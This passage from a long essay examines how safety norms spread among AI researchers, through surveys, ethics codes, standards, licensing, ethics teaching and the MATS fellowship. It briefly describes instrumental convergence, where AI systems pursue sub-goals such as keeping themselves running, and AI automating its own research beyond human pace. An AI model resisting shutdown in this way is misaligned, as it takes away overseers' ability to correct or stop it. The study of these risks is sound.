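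Agreement can be shallow in other ways. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Some may have thought that a responsible researcher ought to be concerned, whatever the size of the danger. Two thirds of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should bear responsibility for their effects, but nearly a quarter said their chief worry was how other people would use the technology. The London team saw signs of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its use.

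### Who answers, and who objects to the question

The 2023 survey drew strong criticism from people invited to take it, some of whom explained their objections in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who expect AI to bring doom. For some questions, respondents had to suppose that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

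Other critics noted that part of the survey's funding came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has campaigned on existential risk from AI. Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on model cards, ignored her invitation to take part. She suspected that people with less email to answer, often junior researchers, were more likely to respond. She also noted that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

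AI Impacts, which runs the survey, answers many of these complaints in its *FAQ*. The survey invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey, but it does not answer Dietterich's objection, because a leading question can influence people who have never thought about the subject at least as much as those who have.

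Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording can greatly affect answers. They cite a study in which two ways of asking college graduates about the existential risk from AI produced estimates that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The 5% median is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but better evidence that many researchers, when asked, do not dismiss it.

AI Impacts criticises the London survey for its low response rate, for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and for not reporting any attempt to measure whether non-respondents held different views. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. But they think that asking researchers for probabilities is a worse mistake, because it treats them as prophets and hides how unsure and divided they are. Their sample ranged from theorists to social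 scientists who study AI, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey therefore provides little evidence about frontier companies, whose employees have the most direct influence over how the most capable models are built and tested.

Different groups can answer even the same question very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the same sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

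All of these answers are also getting old, and researchers' expectations can change quickly. Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast for when AI would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round, held in 2024, and includes the phrase "sooner than we thought" in its title. Opinions about the risks may also have changed since then, although the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023.

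### Would researchers worry more if they knew more?

Field suspected that many sceptics did not know the arguments. He asked his 111 respondents how well they knew several concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that concept fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that misbehaved, compared with 41% of the others.

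Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged. They knew the concepts and were by far the most worried, so this small group could have produced much of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

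In an experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no significant effect from any of the texts. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, we would expect a clear statement of them to change opinions more, though reading a few pages can't replace years of contact with a subject.

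### What people can say at work

Colleagues may influence researchers more than reading does. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. Such systems could design better successors, which could do the same in turn, at a pace humans might be unable to follow. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

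Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while those at universities were more divided and often expected major obstacles. All seven current employees of frontier companies said they regularly talked about these scenarios at work, and some added that their leaders encouraged it. A doctoral student, however, said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that in universities, people who don't criticise an idea look as if they don't know enough.

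This looks like acculturation in both places, with social pressure in opposite directions. At universities, researchers damage their reputations by taking the prospect of rapid progress seriously, while at frontier companies this is normal. But the interviews also suggest other explanations. Company researchers had watched AI improve at close range, and one recalled earlier arguments that progress would slow, which had proved wrong. People who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to join such companies. Sceptics added that the companies had reason to exaggerate because they needed to impress investors. Interviews at a single point in time cannot separate these influences, but following people as they change jobs could.

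The sample was also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for safety researchers.

Some of the researchers who named automated research as a severe risk worked for frontier companies, and OpenAI has made building automated researchers one of its main priorities. Concern about safety may lead one researcher to join such a company in the hope of making its work safer and another to stay away, so we can't tell how concerned researchers are from where they work.

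### What researchers say they would refuse

AI researchers have been clearest about refusing work when it involves weapons. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of researchers strongly opposed others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up such work. Three quarters said they would avoid working on it, and 42% of opponents, or 31% of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to. Fewer than 1% of opponents said they would do nothing.

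It is easy to say in a questionnaire that you would resign. The year before the questionnaire, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google then decided not to renew the contract. This shows that employees can act together on a strong objection, but signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job. The employees were also objecting to military use, and an engineer who refuses to build weapons may still be willing to release an undertested chatbot. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI researchers have turned down a project or a job because they thought it unsafe.

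### When ethics meets a job offer

The nearest substitute is a study of people choosing their first employer. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Among those whose universities the team checked, nearly all had to study some ethics for their degree. The researchers told potential participants only that they wanted to help teachers understand students' views on the job search, so that an interest in ethics would not affect who took part.

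Students first listed the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them in a job. The researchers then asked whether they would mind if their labour served the military, or a company that exploited workers, damaged the environment, invaded people's privacy or harmed their mental health. If a student's answers clashed with their applications, the researchers showed them examples of the company's conduct and asked for their thoughts. For instance, a student who objected to military work but had applied to Amazon would see a question about Amazon's military contracts.

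On average, students ranked pay highest, at 2.31 out of 7, and ethical concerns lowest of the six listed considerations, at 5.01. 65% of students had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who had applied to a company despite a concern about something it did, only 55% said that knowing about it made them less likely to apply there.

The others gave various reasons. About a fifth said salary and prestige outweighed their concerns, and about as many wanted to know more about the particular role. Some thought every large company did such things. Others argued that somebody else would take the job if they turned it down, much the same reasoning that discouraged AI developers from delaying releases. Canadians more often said they were desperate for any job, and one student was ready to "take internships from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Americans more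 often mentioned money and career prospects.

The students had already sent their applications, so the results show what they did as well as what they believed. But they might not have accepted the jobs they applied for, and the 55% who became less likely to apply were only stating an intention. The sample was too small to represent all computer science students. Abdalla and colleagues note that people who answer surveys without payment tend to be more socially engaged, so the average student may care even less about these issues. None of the five concerns was AI safety, and an established researcher with several offers can refuse one more easily than a graduate with no others. The study therefore doesn't show how many AI researchers would put safety before pay, but it is a reason to doubt that most of those who call safety important would do so.

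Abdalla and colleagues also asked students how their field as a whole felt about each issue. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violated privacy, only 1% thought the field was. The researchers conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care. The comparison may exaggerate the mistake, because most students were not strongly concerned, and a student describing the typical view would have been right to say so. But students also overestimated indifference. On harm to mental health, 26% had no concern themselves, while 43% thought the field had none.

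If students misjudge one another, their job searches help sustain the mistake. Nobody sees a private objection, so it cannot help anyone reach their threshold, in Granovetter's sense. A student who has doubts but applies anyway looks like one who has none, and a student who quietly decides not to apply sets no example.

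## Do professional bodies, codes and standards shape how AI is built?

AI has professional societies, ethical codes and technical standards, but there is little evidence that they have changed how people build AI. They also give engineers much less backing than surgeons have. If a hospital manager asks for an unsafe operation, every surgeon the manager could turn to has the same duty to refuse and the same licence to lose. Surgeons therefore have less reason to argue that somebody else would do the work if they refused, which is how some students justified applying to companies they disapproved of.

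### What a profession can take away

Medicine controls who may enter it, through degrees, exams and licences. Civil engineering does the same for those who carry final responsibility. In the United States, for example, an engineer generally needs a state licence to approve the plans for a bridge. Members of both professions have a duty to the public as well as to whoever pays them. Boards investigate complaints and can suspend or expel people, who then lose the right to practise, and this power gives the other requirements much of their force.

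Computing has two large professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Both have codes of ethics and can expel members, but neither controls who may work in the field. ACM's code, adopted in 1972 and last revised in 2018, commits members to avoiding harm and putting the public good first.

ACM's ethics committee judges complaints that people file about members. ACM SIGCHI, the association's group for research on how people use computers, lists penalties such as bans from conferences, awards and elected office, some of them for life. ACM says anyone who receives a penalty has 30 days to appeal. Such bans can hurt academics, whose careers depend on conferences, but they might barely affect an engineer at an AI company. Nobody has to join ACM to build AI, so even an expelled member can keep working.

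People also learn what their group disapproves of when they hear that a member has been disciplined. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, has noted that some people want ACM to disclose more about the violations it finds.

### Why principles change so little

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many had adopted much the same principles as medical ethics, including preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the resemblance is misleading because AI lacks the institutions that medicine has for putting such principles into practice.

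Doctors broadly agree that they work for the patient's health, and professional codes and regulation oblige them to put the patient first. AI developers mostly work for companies, whose managers press them to cut costs, and they have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect. Medicine has also had centuries to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, and later versions gave patients more say. After scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, the United States drew up principles for research on people. Ethics committees and licensing boards now apply such principles to particular cases and can punish those who ignore them.

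People can sincerely disagree about what fairness means. When a short list of principles includes fairness without defining it, that disagreement stays hidden until a developer has to write the software. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi report an example from a standards expert. An American rule of thumb treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. According to the expert, a system that followed a standard based on that rule would be illegal in Britain.

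Mittelstadt's comparison doesn't measure how much each institution contributes to doctors' good conduct, and he concedes that medicine's standards have not eliminated negligence. But it does show that without those institutions, people have to rely for protection on a developer's conscience or on a company's fear of bad press, which lasts only as long as the public is paying attention.

### Should AI engineers need a licence?

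Mittelstadt proposes licensing the developers of high-risk AI. A licence could give an engineer grounds to refuse unsafe work, since any licensed replacement would have the same duty to refuse it.

But nobody yet knows what the exam should test, and Mittelstadt himself supplies much of the case against licensing. AI developers come from many disciplines, share no standard of care, and may never find out what harm a design decision did. Large teams in several countries build a system that no single member fully understands, so investigators can rarely trace a fault to one person whose licence they could withdraw. A national licence also wouldn't stop an unlicensed team abroad from publishing a model that anyone can download.

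Software engineers have debated licensing before. The ACM opposed it in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not solve the problem of unreliable software. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it, since engineers didn't need the licence to work.

These objections apply most strongly to licensing everyone who trains a model. A government could instead require one qualified person to approve each high-risk system, as an engineer approves a bridge. But that person would need an agreed standard to judge the system by, and AI developers mostly lack the kind that bridge builders have.

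### An experiment with ACM's code

ACM says its code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The study used 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma at work. Most came from questions programmers had posted online, and the rest from an earlier study of business ethics.

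Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers told 34 students and 56 professionals that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one vignette, they could download data to a personal drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

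The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the vignette about collecting users' data, 8 of the 29 students with the code chose one of the options, compared with 15 of the 34 without it. Professionals differed in the same direction, though by less. Neither difference was significant, and with 11 vignettes some gaps will appear by chance. The comparison group had also just heard that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to that message, not whether talking about ethics matters at all.

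McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, because software engineering researchers interviewed in a pilot had been reluctant to discuss their own dilemmas. Reading a code once is also different from belonging to a professional body for years. If a code works by acculturation, it works because colleagues know it, mention it in meetings and think less of people who break it. It may also give someone who already objects to a task a respectable reason to refuse. An online questionnaire can't test either effect well, because it involves no colleagues or boss. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, but others found no effect.

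Of the 105 professionals in the study, all with at least five years' experience, 54 had not been familiar with ACM beforehand. A code can hardly shape a field if half the practitioners don't know the organisation that published it.

The researchers also found a hint that knowing about a real scandal might work better. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected when regulators were testing a diesel car and reduced its emissions only then. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked whether they had recognised any news stories. None of them had said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.013).

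In a review of the experiment, *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, Anandayuvaraj (2022) calls the sample very small. The experiment did not randomly assign students to learn about the Volkswagen scandal, so those who followed such news may have been more cautious to begin with. Volkswagen was also caught and lost about 30 billion dollars, so the students may have learned to fear punishment rather than to dislike cheating. A university ethics course could test the effect of such cases by teaching them to a random half of its students.

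### How a technical standard could carry a habit

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to make, test or manage something. It can be far more specific than a code of ethics. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) argues that standards could spread a culture of safety among AI developers.

In Cihon's account, adopting a standard begins by setting an expectation. A company that adopts a transparency standard declares that transparency matters and accepts that outsiders have a stake in how it works. Its researchers then have to repeat the required steps until they become routine. Developers can also build the steps into their tools. Cihon imagines software that makes a researcher complete a checklist of risks and ways to reduce them before training a model. Such software would reach people who had never heard of the standard.

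Filling in a checklist repeatedly may teach researchers to think about risk, or it may only teach them to complete the checklist quickly. Hugging Face's built-in template for model cards is close to Cihon's last step, and developers often fill in its risk sections with generic disclaimers.

Cihon also explains why some standards spread more easily than others. Every maker of wireless equipment gains from following the Wi-Fi standard, so nobody has to enforce it. A pollution standard imposes costs on a company for other people's benefit, so somebody has to check compliance and reward it. This can work even when compliance is expensive. Certification under ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet there were over 360,000 certifications in 2017. Companies wanted the better reputation it gave them with regulators. But Cihon acknowledges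 that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems, and he thought that a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community.

### Who writes AI standards, and who uses them

In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that contributes to international AI standards, and no leading AI organisation sat on the British equivalent. A 2025 study of AI standards by Roberts and Ziosi drew on interviews with 50 experts who write, use or compete with such standards.

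The experts said that some large technology companies have great influence over standards-setting, while several developers of advanced AI, such as OpenAI, hardly take part. Each country has one vote in the main international bodies, but a multinational company can place its staff on several national committees. One interviewee contrasted experts whom big companies pay to work on standards 80 hours a week with people from civil society who struggle to find five hours a week.

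Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few organisations use the resulting standards. The main exception is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work, which Anthropic has adopted. The study focused on standards for bias in language models, and some interviewees had an interest in promoting their own institution's standards. No public dataset records which companies use which standards, so nobody can check these impressions against a count.

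Cihon's distinction helps to explain OpenAI's absence. Internet companies had to agree on standards for their equipment to work together, whereas an AI company can sell its model without agreeing with anyone about safety. Standards are also slow to write. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) typically takes 18 to 36 months. In 2019, Cihon expected the earlier standards in IEEE's series on AI ethics to take about another year, but one of them, on bias in algorithms, is dated 2024.

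Government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have been publishing documents that serve much the same purpose as formal standards, and they work faster than the traditional standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi therefore advise the traditional bodies to standardise well-established practices and leave the newest testing methods to these groups. If written guidance does spread safety norms among frontier companies, it may well be guidance that the companies helped to write.

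The law could increase the use of formal standards. European bodies are writing standards that companies will be able to use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. But a company that adopts a standard for that reason is responding to the law, so the adoption is weak evidence of the company's culture.

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would not necessarily change how a company does its safety research. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a company can comply with the standard without publishing its analysis plans in advance or asking outsiders to challenge its safety claims.

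### When a standard gives cover

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards for auditing AI are actively harmful because they multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images. An audit designed for the original version would have missed much of what the product could now do. Risks can also change while a model stays the same. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to pursue multi-step plans. Earlier audits had not tested for this.

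A company that passes an outdated audit can still advertise the result, which Manheim and colleagues call "safety washing". A product can also pass a test without meeting the standard in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they passed emissions tests but exceeded the legal limits on the road. Where several standards compete, a company can choose the least demanding one. Mittelstadt notes that companies' public commitments to ethical principles also give lawmakers a reason not to regulate.

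This case against standards rests mainly on how fast AI changes, and much less on examples of AI companies that became careless because they had met a standard. An outdated test may still be better than none, particularly for a company that would otherwise do nothing. The danger is greatest when customers or regulators treat a pass as proof of safety.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to keep audit methods up to date. It would draw on the example of the bodies that set rules for accounting, medicines and nuclear power. Auditors would examine how a company collects data, trains models and monitors them after release, as well as the finished product. They would also assess the company's safety culture and, like financial auditors, have access to confidential information. People harmed by AI systems would have a say in what the audits cover.

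Such a board would find it hard to be both quick and inclusive. Roberts and Ziosi heard that newcomers to standards committees sometimes reopened questions on which members had nearly agreed, which slowed the work further. The board would also need someone with authority to back its standards, as the American securities regulator does by requiring listed companies to follow accounting standards. Without similar backing, the board's standards could become one more set for companies to choose from.

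### A code for safety researchers

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of research norms for people who study AI safety. Safety papers often have to show that a system will not do something, even rarely and even when someone is trying to make it. That takes stronger evidence than showing that a system can do something, as most AI papers do.

Navaie's code has eight principles. Researchers should publish their plans and materials in advance, report failures and conflicts of interest, and claim no more than their evidence supports. They should get outsiders to try to replicate and break their results, and preserve their data and models so others can check them later. They should also red-team routinely, keep a running record of what is still uncertain, and clearly separate speculation from fact.

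The requirements are stricter for research with higher stakes. An early theoretical paper would mainly have to label its conjectures, declare conflicts of interest and list its uncertainties, while research that a company uses to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous details or share them only with vetted outsiders, but a committee would have to approve this and sign a public record of the decision.

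Navaie has tested parts of the scheme on a very small scale. He checked ten safety papers, with no second scorer, and found that nine discussed their limitations in some substance but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external red-teaming of its main claim. Separately, he scored eight influential papers against the principles on a scale from 0 to 2. A colleague also scored three of them and agreed with 83% of his scores. This suggests that other people can apply the criteria, but it does not show that following them makes research more reliable. Navaie calls the code a proposal, not a validated intervention.

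The code would also need some editing before anyone could enforce it. One list gives the eighth principle as separating speculation from fact, but the scoring guide gives it as explaining how decision-makers should use a result.

The code currently binds nobody. Navaie expects few laboratories to adopt it alone, because they would have to do extra work while their competitors moved ahead. Most have what Granovetter calls a high threshold, meaning they would adopt it only after many others had. Navaie suggests that conferences and journals make parts of the code a condition of publication, that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important claims, and that regulators and large buyers ask for the same evidence. Random checks would make it riskier to comply only on paper. Smaller research groups would need money and computing power to keep up.

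Those measures would turn the code into a formal compliance regime. They would constrain university researchers most, who need publications and grants. A frontier company can publish a safety claim on its own website, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4 technical report, one of the eight papers in Navaie's exercise. No conference had to accept that report, so only the company's customers, regulators or staff could have insisted on more.

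## Does training change what people do?

Employees can insist on better evidence for a safety claim only if they know what good evidence looks like and think it is their job to ask for it. Some could learn this before they join a company, in an ethics course at university or in the programmes that AI safety organisations run for newcomers. Students who take ethics courses report more confidence, and many people who complete the safety programmes go on to work in the field. But nobody seems to have shown that either kind of training makes people act more safely at work.

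### Ethics lessons inside technical courses

When universities taught computing ethics only as a separate course, students did not reliably apply it in their technical work. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme therefore puts short ethics modules inside technical courses. Ethics specialists and computer science teachers design the modules together, and each module usually takes one class session or less (Dougherty, 2026, *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*).

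Dougherty suggests how this could work in the theory of computation, the one major subfield for which Harvard had no modules by the end of 2023. Students of the subject learn Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way. After the proof, the teacher could spend fifteen minutes asking which products promise something the theorem rules out, such as a tool whose maker guarantees that it will detect harmful behaviour in any software. This would give students practice in checking sales claims against the theorem.

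Many computing students never get ethics lessons. Dougherty cites a review of 250 computing programmes in which 33% required a separate ethics course. Another review, of 100 American bachelor's programmes, also counted ethics lessons embedded in other courses and found that 55% required some ethics teaching. A third review found ethics content in only 12% of technical machine-learning courses, the courses future AI developers are most likely to take.

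Teachers usually evaluate ethics lessons by asking students about them. In Harvard's pilot, 85% of students agreed that the ethics lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues it discussed, according to Abdalla and colleagues' review of earlier research. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the lecture had a lasting effect.

Diane Horton and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, wrote a questionnaire about students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical problems. First-year students scored higher after a single module in a technical course, and a follow-up study found the same effect. But adding more modules in the same term did not make students more confident. Their scores fell between terms, and new modules only brought them back to the earlier level.

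This pattern could mean that students' attitudes depend on somebody regularly bringing up ethics, or that students who have just had an ethics lesson give the answers they think their teachers want. In either case, confidence that fades over one holiday may not last through years in a company where nobody mentions ethics.

### What a coefficient of 0.30 means

*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had taken an ethics course with people who hadn't. The researchers surveyed about 470 computing students and professionals in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Of these, 62% said they had completed a course on computing ethics or professionalism. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

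The researchers reported each difference as a standardised coefficient (β). This is how many standard deviations a score rises when the predictor rises by one, among people of the same age, gender, ethnicity and student status. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. The coefficient was 0.30 for personal effectiveness, a person's belief that they can handle ethical issues.

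That number is hard to picture when the predictor is a yes-or-no question, but the study's figures allow a conversion into points on the scale. If 62% of people answer yes, the standard deviation of the answers is √(0.62 × 0.38), or about 0.485. The standard deviation of personal effectiveness was 1.08 points. People who had taken a course therefore scored higher by about

0.30 × 1.08 ÷ 0.485 ≈ 0.67 points.

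The gap is as large as if two in three people had moved up one step, for example from "somewhat agree" to "agree". The same calculation gives the other differences.

| What the scale measures | A typical statement, in short | β | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal effectiveness | I could voice my views on ethical issues in a project | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Belief that workplaces respond | Employers act when staff raise ethical concerns | 0.27 | 0.58 |
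| Faith in technical fixes | With enough resources, computing can solve any problem | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Value placed on ethics training | Every software engineer should learn about software's social effects | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Value placed on marginalised groups' views | Public software needs input from marginalised groups | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.20 |

The result in the third row should worry teachers. Another statement on that scale is that the right technique can always remove bias from a dataset. A developer who believes this may add a filter and consider the problem solved, without asking whether the product should be released at all. Padiyath and colleagues suspect that courses may be teaching students to see ethical problems as technical puzzles. They also mention the less worrying possibility that some respondents may simply have been optimists, since people with more faith in technology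 tended to have more faith in employers too.

The courses may not have caused any of these differences. A student who already feels confident discussing ethics is more likely to choose an ethics course, and a one-time survey can't separate this from an effect of teaching. Confidence is also different from competence. One statement on the personal effectiveness scale is that the respondent knows more about technology's effects on society than most other developers do, which can't be true of everyone who agrees.

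The study's closest measure of conduct came from asking people with industry experience whether they had met an ethical concern at work and, if so, whether they had acted on it, such as by telling a manager or refusing a task. Those who said they had acted scored higher on personal effectiveness and on the belief that workplaces respond. But their actions were self-reported, and speaking up may have made them confident, rather than confidence leading them to speak up. The researchers reported how courses related to scores and how scores related to action, but not whether people who had taken a course acted more often.

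None of these evaluations measured what people do in their jobs. Only a few studies have examined how students apply what they learned, and the closest available evidence is discouraging. Nearly all the students in Abdalla and colleagues' own job-search study had studied some ethics, yet on average they ranked ethical concerns last. In another study that Abdalla and colleagues review, students on a computing ethics course discussed imaginary dilemmas, and few mentioned the ethical theories they had been taught. The code-of-ethics experiment also found no effect on hypothetical decisions, although reading a code involves much less training than taking a course.

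A university that makes an ethics course compulsory could provide a better test. Researchers could compare the last class to graduate without the requirement with the first class that had it, by asking the graduates' colleagues a few years later who had reported problems or delayed a release. Even good teaching might show little effect, because engineers who notice a problem often lack the power to fix it.

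### How an AI safety fellowship works

AI safety organisations train people more intensively. Their field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people, includes online courses, student groups, forums and paid fellowships. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the fellowship programme MATS, estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so a programme that admits about 120 people at a time can influence how the field develops.

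MATS pairs fellows with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the non-profit Redwood Research. Applicants to the programme that begins in January 2027 first described their background, answered written questions and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed and wanted to do experimental research then took tests of coding ability and research judgement. Finally, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, often after interviews or trial tasks, and a matching process combined their rankings with the applicants' own.

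The acceptance rate at MATS fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis of data from MATS (2026), reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and roughly 600 reached the mentors, who made about 120 offers and waitlisted another 63 applicants.

MATS (2026) warns applicants that the programme may not suit people who want a structured curriculum with clear assignments. Fellows in summer 2026 were to spend 12 weeks on a research project, usually their own, with advice from a mentor and a research manager. The programme asks them to write a research plan and later present a poster to members of the AI safety community. They share an office, meals and housing, and have weekly social events. About three quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months.

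Fellowships make it easy to absorb a community's norms, because fellows live among other fellows and may need a mentor's recommendation to get their next job. They can pick up useful habits, such as looking for flaws in a result before announcing it, but they can just as easily pick up the mentor's opinions about which dangers are worth studying.

According to the newest figure on MATS's website, 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an announcement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS gave a figure of 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. The newer figure includes people who finished more recently and may still be studying or looking for work, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the programme has become less successful.

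Job titles are also a poor guide to how safely people work. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, three described their work as "working/interning on AI capabilities". Two of them were helping with pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They may have brought careful habits to that work or only helped build a more powerful model.

Alumni value the programme for more than what it teaches. Of the 123 respondents to a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with getting them a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply.

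### When selection looks like an effect of training

A high placement rate can come entirely from choosing the right people. Suppose that a fellowship has no effect on anyone's career, and that 1,000 people apply for its 100 places. Of the applicants, 300 are determined to work in AI safety, and 80% of them will end up in the field. The other 700 are only curious, and 20% of them will. The selectors are good at spotting determination, so they admit 90 determined applicants and 10 curious ones, and 74% of the fellows go on to work in AI safety.

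| | Admitted | Now in AI safety | Rejected | Now in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined applicants | 90 | 72 | 210 | 168 |
| Curious applicants | 10 | 2 | 690 | 138 |
| Total | 100 | 74 (74%) | 900 | 306 (34%) |

In this invented example, the organisers could truthfully advertise that 74% of their alumni work in AI safety, more than twice the rate among the people they rejected, even though the training did nothing. MATS probably does help many of its fellows, if only because it pays them to do research for several months, but we can't work out how much it helps from its 75% figure.

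A fair comparison needs groups that were equally likely to succeed beforehand. The cleanest method would be to choose by lottery among applicants whom the mentors consider about equally good, then find out two years later where the winners and losers work. MATS could also compare the last people it admitted with those on its waiting list, who may be quite similar because selection is imprecise. The unsigned analysis found that scores on one coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how highly mentors rated fellows' work afterwards.

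With about 60 people in each group, even a gap of 15 percentage points could arise by chance, so the researchers would have to combine several rounds of the programme. Some people on the waiting list will also get a late offer or join another fellowship, which would make the effect look smaller. The comparison would still only show where people work. To learn about safety norms, researchers would have to check what people do there, such as whether former fellows are more likely than similar colleagues to publish results that embarrass their employer.

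### How the AI safety community forms its beliefs

Fellowships are one of several ways newcomers learn what AI safety researchers think. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied several others in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that we should give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.

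According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, the study examined four activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities support one another. For example, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon makes a career in safety seem urgent, and a prize shows newcomers which questions established members consider important. Members take jobs in companies, universities and government, so the community's ideas reach people who have never visited its forums.

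Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. The student later takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. Nobody has ordered this student to worry about AI. Online arguments help persuade the student, but the student's friends, reading and career also come to depend on the same ideas.

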